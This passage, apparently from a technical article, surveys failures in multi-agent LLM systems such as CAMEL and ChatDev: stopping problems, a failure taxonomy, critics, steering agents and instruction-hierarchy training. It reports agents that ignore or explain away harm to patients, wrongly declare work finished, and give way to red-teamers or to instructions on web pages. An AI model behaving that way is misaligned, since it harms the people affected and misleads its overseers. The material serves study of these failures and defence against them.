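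Another option is to have a separate model, rather than either agent, decide when to stop. Luo and Laban used one that read only the last few messages and let the conversation continue if the client still had worries or asked a new question. This suits a chat, because its last messages usually show whether it has reached a natural end. It wouldn't work for the trading bot, because the agents' last messages could be friendly even if the program was broken.

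### The cost of going on

Li and colleagues set the message limit to control cost, which grows roughly with the square of a conversation's length because the agents reread the earlier messages before writing each new one. A 40-message conversation involves 780 message readings, or 156,000 tokens if each message has 200, although the agents write only 8,000. The example program in CAMEL-AI's current guide allows 100 messages, which would bring the total to 990,000. The system prompts add to these figures, but only in proportion to the number of messages.

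Even very short messages take a lot of computation late in a conversation, because the model rereads the earlier messages before writing each new one. Suppose the agents finish their work after 30 messages and spend the next ten saying goodbye. The model rereads a total of 87,000 tokens during the work. It then rereads at least 6,000 tokens before each goodbye, or at least 60,000 in total, to produce a few dozen unnecessary words.

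### Fourteen kinds of failure

Cemri and colleagues, who asked ChatDev for the Wordle game without a fixed word list, also made the most widely used classification of failures in multi-agent systems. They collected 1,642 traces (records of complete runs) from seven frameworks used for programming, mathematics and general tasks. The frameworks didn't include CAMEL, but 330 of the traces came from ChatDev, which uses inception prompting.

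Six experts began by reading about 150 traces, which averaged over 15,000 lines each. They started without a list of expected failures, described what went wrong, and grouped their descriptions into types. Three annotators then labeled the same traces independently, five at a time, and revised the definitions whenever they disagreed. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

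Here *p*ₒ is the share of labels on which two annotators agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It reached 0.88 in the final rounds, after the annotators had settled many of their differences. On two systems they hadn't used to develop the definitions, it was 0.79, which is probably a better guide to how clear the definitions are.

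OpenAI's o1 then labeled the whole collection. It agreed with the experts on 94% of labels, but high agreement is easy to reach because most failures are absent from most traces. Its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.77. It found 77% of the failures the experts had marked, and the experts had also marked 83% of the failures it reported.

The final classification has 14 types of failure in three categories:

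| Category | Failure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Repeating steps | 15.7% |
| | Not recognizing when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Disobeying the task | 11.8% |
| | Losing the conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Disobeying the role | 1.5% |
| Coordination | Acting against one's own reasoning | 13.2% |
| | Drifting from the task | 7.4% |
| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
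| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| Checking | Checking wrongly | 9.1% |
| | Checking incompletely or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Stopping too early | 6.2% |

Agents failed to recognize that a task was finished twice as often as they stopped too early. Together with poor checking, these two problems made up about 36% of all failures. Disobeying a role, which would include role flipping, was among the least common failures.

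### What the percentages measure

The percentages that the researchers call the "prevalence" of each failure must be shares of all the failures found, because the 14 figures add up to 100% even though one run can have several failures. More than 15.7% of runs repeated a step. o1 found repetition in 327 of a group of 400 runs that used open models, and those 327 alone are 20% of all 1,642 runs.

The shares also depend on which systems the researchers happened to include. The clearest example is a comparison of ChatDev with MetaGPT, whose agents follow a fixed procedure instead of discussing the work. Each system ran 100 times on the same programming tasks with the same model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B:

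| Failure | ChatDev | MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating steps | 96 | 35 |
| Not recognizing when to stop | 94 | 3 |
| Stopping too early | 1 | 47 |
| Checking incompletely or not at all | 16 | 51 |

ChatDev's agents almost always went on too long, while MetaGPT's often stopped too soon. Much of the difference is probably because ChatDev's agents have to decide for themselves when a conversation is over, while MetaGPT's follow a fixed procedure. The model also matters. With CodeLlama-7B, a weaker model, agents in both systems often failed to recognize when the task was finished (in 97 runs of ChatDev and 76 of MetaGPT).

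Later researchers have applied the classification to other kinds of systems and found different results. In *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), where agents could consult stronger models, the two dominant errors in failed runs were incorrect checking and ignoring another agent's input. The latter made up only 1.9% of failures in the original collection. The percentages in the original paper have also changed between versions, so *Maat* (2026) leaves out the figures for individual failures.

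*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compares the 14 types of failure listed by Cemri and colleagues with 65 types drawn from earlier research and from problems reported on GitHub, a site where developers share code. About 63% of the GitHub cases belonged to types with no counterpart in the list, though the list makes finer distinctions about how agents coordinate. A person using CAMEL may therefore run into many ordinary software problems that the list doesn't cover.

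Li and colleagues saw assistants in CAMEL repeat instructions, even though its agents have separate contexts. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) argues that repeated steps, lost history and restarted conversations don't arise when each agent has its own context, which seems too strong, at least for repetition.

### Two changes to ChatDev

Cemri and colleagues tried to repair ChatDev by rewriting its prompts and, in another version, by changing its workflow. They tested each version with GPT-4o on 32 requests for small programs, such as a chess game or a body-mass calculator, and on HumanEval, a standard set of programming exercises:

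| Version | Success on the 32 requests | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.0% | 89.6% |
| New prompts | 34.4% | 90.3% |
| New workflow | 40.6% | 91.5% |

The paper's main text reports these gains as +9.4% and +15.6%. These are percentage points, and on 32 requests they amount to three and five more working programs. Gains this small could easily be partly due to chance, and the improvements on HumanEval were even smaller.

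The paper attributes the first gain to a new prompt that gives the chief executive agent the final say on ending conversations. In ChatDev, either agent can end a conversation by sending a marker, and the chief product officer sometimes did so before the two had dealt with all the requirements. But the researchers also rewrote the other agents' prompts to state whom each agent reports to and to tell the tester to look for unusual cases, so the chief executive's final say may have contributed little. The new prompts also drop the statement, also used in CAMEL, that the agents "share a common interest".

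The main text attributes the larger gain to checking the program against its high-level objective, but the appendix describes a broader change. The original ChatDev goes through its phases once, whereas the new version can return to earlier steps and ends only when the chief technology officer agent confirms that the program satisfies all the reviews, or after a maximum number of repetitions. This gives the agents more attempts as well as a stricter ending, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two.

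The researchers also replaced a pair of agents in AG2 with a problem solver, a programmer and a verifier, and let only the verifier end the conversation by declaring a solution. They ran 200 mathematics problems six times. With GPT-4, accuracy hardly changed (84.8% with the pair and 85.5% with the three agents), while a better prompt for the original pair raised it to 89.8%. With GPT-4o, each change raised accuracy from about 84% to 89%. Reserving the final decision for one agent can therefore help, but a clearer prompt helped at least as much here.

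### Repetition in successful runs

Repetition is the most common failure on the list, but stopping agents when they repeat themselves could end runs that would have succeeded. Cemri and colleagues found repetition in 20% of successful ChatDev runs and 20% of failed ones. They found agents failing to recognize that the task was finished only in failed runs, though the 10% they report probably represents just two of those runs.

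Larger studies of newer models found the same pattern. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applied the classification to 310 runs in which a single agent investigated faults in computer systems. More than 90% of the successful runs with Kimi-K2 contained repeated steps. Runs usually failed when the agent stopped too early or didn't recognize when to stop. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones.

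The two papers explain the repetition differently. Sebin and colleagues suggest that an agent may have good reason to check the same measurement again, for example to see whether a repair has worked. Jha and colleagues examined repeated tool calls and found no sign of such useful repetition. Most came from agents retrying a failed call without correcting it. An agent can evidently waste some steps and still succeed, so stopping it at the first repetition would end many good runs. It would be better to stop it only after several repetitions have produced nothing new.

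Wrong checking distinguished failed runs more clearly:

| Model | Wrong checking in failed runs | In successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi-K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

These are associations, and a hard task could cause both the failure and the trouble with checking or stopping, since an agent that can't find the fault has no correct moment to stop. Sebin and colleagues recommend that a program require outside evidence, such as a cleared alarm, before it lets an agent finish, and this advice doesn't depend on the cause. CAMEL's program could likewise run a trading bot's code before accepting the code word. This check would have caught the two functions with the same name, but it wouldn't catch a working program that takes risks the person never wanted.

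These agents worked alone, so difficulty with stopping isn't limited to conversations between agents. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) also adapts the classification to single agents, removing the category for disobeying a role but keeping the one for stopping too early.

### Agreement as a sign of completion

Agreement between CAMEL's agents may be weak evidence that they have finished their shared task, for reasons that Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) give in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. The researchers had groups of agents debate questions in fields such as medicine, finance and ethics, then analyzed 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer.

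In 94.9% of these debates, the agents failed to recover from a mistake, for example by ignoring a correction. In 83.4%, something went wrong with how they reached agreement. Of the 500 successful debates the researchers also examined, 91.2% contained at least one error. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates (35%), but agents agreed too early in 71% of failed debates, compared with 20% of successful ones. If the initial majority was wrong, the group reached the right answer only about a third of the time.

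Letting the agents talk for longer didn't reliably help. Once they had agreed on a mistaken reading of the question, they tended to keep it. Using seven agents instead of three didn't significantly reduce failures either. Giving agents access to relevant documents had the largest effect, cutting the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions. The agents also became more confident over time even when they were wrong, so Pitre and colleagues advise against using confidence alone to decide when to stop.

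CAMEL's AI user decides in much the same way, since its prompt tells it to continue until it "thinks" the task is complete. Unlike a debater, it directs the work instead of offering a rival answer. But it is even less likely to receive an independent objection, because its only partner wrote the solution. The debates also used open models, many of them small, so stronger models may recover more often.

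### Limits outside the agents

A fixed limit on messages or tool calls stops the agents even if both are mistaken about their progress. Most popular frameworks offer one, but developers don't always use it. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could continue indefinitely. Their tool reported 74, and they confirmed 68, in 47 projects. None of the 68 had an effective fixed limit. Fourteen were conversations between agents with no limit on turns, and in 26 the decision to stop depended on a model's output.

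These loops affected fewer than 1% of the projects, but the tool can find only loops that are visible in the code. It can't detect two agents that stay within a generous limit but make no progress, so the study gives little evidence of how often agents waste their turns.

One of the loops came from an attempt to handle something like a flake reply. When the model in an NVIDIA example assistant returned an empty message, the program added "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and tried again. It had no retry limit, so a model that kept returning empty messages could keep the program running and lengthen the context each time. A developer who adds a similar correction for CAMEL's flake replies should also limit retries.

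A limit can also be in the wrong place. Hou and colleagues point out that a cap on one agent's turns doesn't stop a larger loop that keeps calling that agent. For example, a CAMEL pair inside a bigger system may be limited to 20 messages. If a supervisor keeps rejecting the result and restarting the pair, the bill can still grow without limit, so the larger system needs its own cap.

The agents can reach a limit before they finish the task. CAMEL's program stops at the fortieth message, whether the trading bot is complete or lacks its most important function. The program should therefore show the person which condition ended the conversation, so that they don't mistake an interrupted job for a finished one.

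## Correcting the agents while they work

A starting prompt can forbid the mistakes its writer expects, but it can't respond to what the agents actually do. It works like a heater on a timer, which runs for an hour even if the room is already warm. A thermostat, by contrast, measures the temperature, compares it with a setting and adjusts the heat.

CAMEL's AI user provides some feedback but may be drifting itself, so developers have tried several other ways to notice and correct mistakes:

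| Who notices the problem | What they compare the work with | How the person's intention enters |
|---|---|---|
| A model acting as critic | The specified task | Only through the task description |
| A trained steering agent | The task and the record of the work | Only through the task description |
| An agent responsible for safety | A stated goal and the results of tests | Only through the stated goal |
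| The working agent, trained to rank instructions | Its own system prompt | Only through the prompt |
| The person | What they want | Directly |

Scheduled reminders and repeated system prompts aren't feedback in this sense, because the program sends them whether or not the agents have drifted.

### CAMEL's critic

Li and colleagues included an optional critic in the original method to make the agents easier to control. The agents propose several versions of a message, and the critic, which can be a model or a person, selects one or gives feedback. Li and colleagues compare this process to tree search, in which a program considers several possible next steps before choosing one.

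The example in CAMEL-AI's *Critic Agents and Tree Search* pairs a time traveler, as the AI user, with an experimental physicist. The person's idea is to travel to the past and make changes. Both agents run on GPT-4o mini and write three versions of each message. The time traveler began by proposing three instructions:

1. Research quantum entanglement and wormhole theory.
2. Research quantum entanglement and its possible uses in time travel.
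3. Research the principles of quantum entanglement and how to apply them to time travel.

The critic, also a model, chose the third instruction. It faulted the second for leaving out wormhole theory, although the third leaves it out too. The program passed the third instruction to the physicist, who wrote three solutions, and the critic chose the first. That instruction and solution became the first round of the conversation.

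All three solutions suggested that entangled particles could carry information instantly, which physics rules out. The critic praised the winning solution for covering faster-than-light communication. Even if the critic had noticed the error, its prompt would still have required it to choose one of the options.

Selection works best when the proposals have different faults. If each of three proposals has a 40% chance of a serious mistake and the mistakes are independent, all three are wrong only 6.4% of the time (0.4³), so a good critic can usually find a sound one. If the proposals always share their mistakes, all three are wrong 40% of the time, and the critic can't help. Three answers from one model to the same prompt are likely to share many mistakes.

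A model critic also receives the person's intention only through the specified task, which the program copies into the critic's prompt. In its explanations, the time-travel critic mentioned designing a time machine and minimizing disruption to the timeline. Neither was in the person's idea, so both probably came from the task specifier. If the specifier left out a limit on the trading bot's risk, the prompt would give a critic no reason to reject a solution that spends all the money on one stock.

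By default, the critic's context includes at most six previous messages, according to CAMEL-AI's *CriticAgent*. This limit keeps the critic's instructions prominent and removes old examples that could mislead it, but makes gradual drift harder to see. With three proposals per message, using a critic also increases the number of texts the models write in each round from two to eight (six proposals and two verdicts).

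In its guide, CAMEL-AI mentions "some performance gains" from the critic but gives no figures. It also says that asking a model several times and taking the most common answer remains a strong alternative for many tasks. It suggests that developers find ways to give agents informative feedback from their environment, which a critic that only reads text can't supply.

### Checking the work itself

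*From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) describes a critic that works in a copy of the agent's environment. The program tells the critic to stop pursuing the task and verify what the agent has done. The critic may use tools to read the application's current state but may not change anything. It then writes a critique and a verdict, and if the work is wrong, it supplies a corrected next step for the agent to run.

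The agent needs to know how far to trust such a critic. The message in *From Uncertainty to Action* instructs it to run the corrected step next. By contrast, the prompts in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) instruct agents to treat feedback as advice and check it against the evidence they have retrieved. Obeying is safer if the critic is usually better informed than the agent, but it also makes a mistaken critic more likely to spoil good work.

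### A trained steering agent

Shen and colleagues trained a separate model to supervise agents as they work. This steering agent reads the task and the record of the work so far. With a single agent, it can leave a short note for the agent's next action, such as an exact search query. In a team, it reviews messages between agents and can let them through, attach a note or send them back for revision.

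Reasoning carefully about every step would be slow, so the steering agent works in two stages. First, it answers yes or no to whether this is a critical moment, meaning one where the next action will strongly influence the outcome. This takes about 0.3 seconds. The program doesn't use the answer itself but the probability *v* that the model assigns to "yes" rather than "no". The developer sets a threshold τ, and the odds of intervening are:

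[*v* / (1 − *v*)] ÷ [τ / (1 − τ)]

If *v* is 0.8 and τ is 0.5, the odds of intervening are 4 to 1, or an 80% chance. Raising τ to 0.9 lowers the chance to about 31%. Developers can therefore change how often the steering agent intervenes by adjusting τ, without retraining the agent. The agent reasons at length and writes a note only when it intervenes, and doing both takes about 30 seconds.

To train it, the researchers stopped a search agent partway through a question and had the steering agent write four different notes. They let the search agent finish twice with each note and twice with none, then compared the scores. Notes that led to better answers earned a reward. The researchers also calculated how much was at stake at that moment. If *b* is the average score without a note and *R*ⱼ the average score with note *j*, the stakes are:

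*q* = (|*R*₁ − *b*| + |*R*₂ − *b*| + |*R*₃ − *b*| + |*R*₄ − *b*|) / 4

The steering agent learned to give a higher *v* to moments with a higher *q*. The formula doesn't distinguish notes that helped from notes that harmed, so the first stage learned to find turning points, whether or not the agent had drifted.

Shen and colleagues tested the steering agent on the same seven question sets as the verifier, scoring each answer by its overlap with the correct one. An untrained steering agent raised the search agent's average from 42.7 to 44.5, and a trained one raised it to 49.4 with about one note per question. That beat both the trained verifier (44.9) and a model trained to plan the work in advance (45.9). When the trained steering agent intervened as often as possible, the score rose by 17.1 points.

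The researchers then used a team with a planner, two searchers, a verifier and a summarizer:

| Steering | Average score | Agent turns per question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5 | 9.2 |
| Untrained, about a quarter of turns | 41.4 | 13.5 |
| Untrained, every handoff | 35.3 | 24.1 |
| Trained, about a quarter of turns | 46.4 | 10.4 |
| Trained, every handoff | 47.8 | 11.9 |

An untrained supervisor made the team perform worse, and more supervision made it worse again. Adding an ordinary chat model to supervise a CAMEL pair could easily have the same effect. Even a trained supervisor helped mainly with questions that required several steps. On two of the three sets of simpler questions, the team did better without its steering.

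Some of the improvement may have come from the steering agent's skill at searching. It ran on a stronger model than the search agent, and its notes could name the next query. Better notes would raise the score even if the search agent had never strayed from its goal. The comparisons don't include the trained model doing the searches itself, which would help separate the effect of search skill from that of keeping the agent on task.

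The skill carried over to search agents running on three other models, whose scores rose by 5.9 to 15.8 points. But the training depended on questions with known answers. To train a steering agent for the trading bot in the same way, developers would need a score for how well each finished bot served the person.

### Who is responsible for the whole

A starting prompt can also make one of the agents responsible for providing feedback. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested whether this makes teams behave more like a single agent. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, had compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks and found the pattern their title describes. (Their first author is not the Shen who led the steering experiments.)

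In the first task of *Aligning AI Teams*, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set the goals of catching at least 95% of cases and spending at most $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal.

The goals conflict by design. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Catching 95% of those cases requires treating at least 27 patients, at an average cost of at least $1,445. A program that stays within the budget can treat only 14, so it misses at least half the cases. In the second task, agents built a news recommender that had to attract readers while avoiding misinformation, and the most popular articles were mostly false.

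The ordinary team had a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. The manager divided the program into eight parts and assigned one to each programmer. The programmers couldn't message each other. Srinivasan and colleagues ran the experiment with five models, usually about 30 times for each model and arrangement.

On the sepsis task, the team's program caught a smaller share of cases than a single agent's. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable model, about 35 with Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and only 1 to 5 with the two other models. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. How a model behaves alone, or even in a team on another task, is therefore a poor guide to how a team will behave.

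The researchers then changed how the team worked:

- In a group chat, all nine agents could raise problems and settle questions.
- With reviews, a programmer couldn't finish a part until a dedicated reviewer, another programmer or the manager approved it. Some reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system.
- With shared responsibility, every programmer was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system.
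- With a safety lead, one programmer was responsible for the safety of the whole system and could change anyone's code.
- With a safety document, the manager wrote down the safety requirements before dividing up the work and gave them to everyone.

The reviews didn't reliably close the gap, even when they focused on safety, and neither did shared responsibility. The next table gives the estimated improvement over the ordinary team for the other changes, in percentage points across the five models:

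| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +24.1 | +12.4 |
| Group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | +31.8 | +8.5 |

Combining a safety lead with a document worked most reliably. A safety lead alone did very well on the sepsis task but hardly helped on the news task. The group chat's average combines very different results, as the chat raised Mythos Preview's sepsis score by 54 points but slightly lowered Opus 4.6's.

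To find out why teams did worse, Srinivasan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, seen that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Mythos Preview teams did all three less often than a single agent, even though any of a team's nine agents could have run the test. Agents that saw a problem sometimes ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent. The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility, after the finding that people are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present.

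These three behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of the difference between single agents and teams on the sepsis task, but only a statistically insignificant 16% on the news task. Unlike the safety lead, the safety document didn't make agents test more, but it seems to have made each programmer's decisions more cautious.

In another test, larger teams wrote consulting proposals, some for unethical projects such as evading sanctions. With Opus 4.1, teams scored worse on ethics than a single consultant. Teams with an independent ethics lead scored better than the single consultant, and adding a document improved their scores further. For most of the other models, the gap between teams and a single consultant was smaller to begin with.

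CAMEL's prompts give both agents a shared interest in the task, which resembles the shared responsibility that didn't reliably help in these results. An inception prompt would probably work better if it made one agent responsible for the whole result, for example with the rule "Test the complete program before you declare the task done, and have any unsafe part rewritten." The AI user is the obvious choice for this role, but it would need a tool for running code. The results also suggest including in the task a short list of limits that both agents can read.

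A pair may have less trouble with diffusion of responsibility than a team of nine. The study tested only Claude models and used a single agent's behavior as the target. The instructions didn't specify how the agents should balance lives against costs, so a higher safety score means a more cautious program, but not necessarily the balance a particular hospital wanted.

### Training models to rank instructions

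Developers can also train models to resist messages that conflict with their starting prompt. OpenAI ranks system messages first, followed by developer messages, user messages and tool output. An agent's system prompt therefore takes priority over its partner's messages, which carry the "user" label.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking precisely. Let *B*₀ be all possible replies and *C*ᵢ the replies that satisfy the instructions at level *i*, starting with the highest. The acceptable replies are then:

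*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if any reply satisfies both, and otherwise *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁

A model follows a lower-ranked instruction only if doing so doesn't break a higher-ranked one. If the trader tells the programmer to stop writing "Solution:", the programmer should refuse, because its system prompt requires the word, but it should obey if told to put all the money into one company, because nothing in its system prompt forbids that. The ranking also protects any mistakes the task specifier introduced into the prompt.

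Early tests were discouraging. *Control Illusion* (2025) gave models conflicting formatting or style instructions in the system prompt and the user message. Even when the prompt stated which instruction had priority, GPT-4o, the best model on simple instructions, obeyed the right one only 63.8% of the time. On longer, more detailed instructions, the best model, Claude, did so 47.5% of the time.

Guo and colleagues then trained GPT-5-Mini on such conflicts. The tasks were easy, such as never revealing a password, so the model failed mostly because it ranked the conflicting instructions poorly, rather than because it lacked ability. Another model kept inventing messages to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule, and a short program scored its replies. The researchers also included harmless requests that looked forbidden, because a model could otherwise earn a high score by refusing everything.

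Across 16 tests, the share of replies that followed the higher-priority instruction rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The researchers also paid people to try to get the model to break its rules, and these people, who could keep refining their attempts, succeeded on 36.2% of tasks before the training and 11.7% after it. But the training also made the model use people's preferred style of reply less often, and its win rate against the older o1 on ordinary chat questions fell from 71% to 66%.

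The training also made other corrections less useful. Repeating the higher-ranked instruction after the conflicting message helped the original model but slightly reduced its ability. Such additions helped the trained model less and reduced its ability more, and some made it worse at following the ranking of instructions. Developers who add reminders to an inception prompt should therefore retest them whenever they change models.

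Models still differ widely in how well they handle conflicting instructions. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations, whose overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. On average, they followed the system prompt over a conflicting user message 84.6% of the time. When the user's message conflicted with text returned by a tool, they followed the user only 69.6% of the time. An agent that resists its partner may therefore still obey an instruction on a web page. Each test had only one user message, so the results don't show whether a model would keep resisting for 20 rounds.

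This kind of training should help prevent role flipping, because an instruction from the AI assistant conflicts directly with the AI user's prompt. It is less suited to stopping agents from echoing messages or copying earlier mistakes, because they do these things without being instructed to.

The ranking can also make it harder for a person to correct the agents. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that models learn fewer than five fixed levels of authority, and that it is unclear whether they can handle more. If the program sends a critic's advice, the partner's instruction and the person's correction all as user messages, the labels don't show which message matters most. If the correction contradicts the starting prompt, the ranking means the agent should follow the prompt. For the correction to take priority, the program would have to send it under a higher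 label or rewrite the prompt.

### Approval by a person

Only a person can compare the work with an intention that nobody wrote down. CAMEL lets a person act as critic, but this loses much of the time that inception prompting was supposed to save. In a conversation of 40 messages with three proposals each, the person would have to read 120 proposals. At 150 words each, that is 18,000 words, or 75 minutes at 240 words per minute. The agents would also have to wait for every choice.

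Less frequent approval saves time but lets mistakes continue for longer. Suppose a conversation has 20 rounds, a mistake is equally likely in any of them, and the person notices it at the next checkpoint:

| Checkpoint after every | Interruptions | Average further rounds before the person sees the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 20 | 0 |
| 5 rounds | 4 | 2 |
| 10 rounds | 2 | 4.5 |
| 20 rounds | 1 | 9.5 |

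This calculation is generous, because someone who knows nothing about programming won't notice many mistakes in code at any checkpoint. They can more easily judge the specified task. Approving it before the agents start takes one interruption and a few sentences of reading, and lets the person catch a wrong assumption before the agents build on it. Laban and colleagues also found that models handle late requirements badly, which is another reason to check the task at the start. Agents that use tools need a second checkpoint before any action they can't undo, such as placing a real trade.

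Another option is to interrupt the person only when a critic finds a problem it can't resolve. *Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture for Traceable, Risk-Aware Human-AI Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) describes a critic that can accept an answer, send it back for revision a limited number of times, or refer it to a person. When the critic refers an answer, it gives the person the proposed answer, the checks that answer failed and the minimum extra information needed. The person can overrule the critic, and the system records their approval.

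This design preserves most of the agents' autonomy, but only if the critic involves the person at the right times. The agents in the AM-Bench experiment rarely asked about constraints missing from their instructions, which is a reason to doubt that it will. A fixed rule would be more reliable for decisions that usually depend on the person's preferences. For example, the program could require the agents to ask how much money the trading bot may lose before they write any code that spends it.
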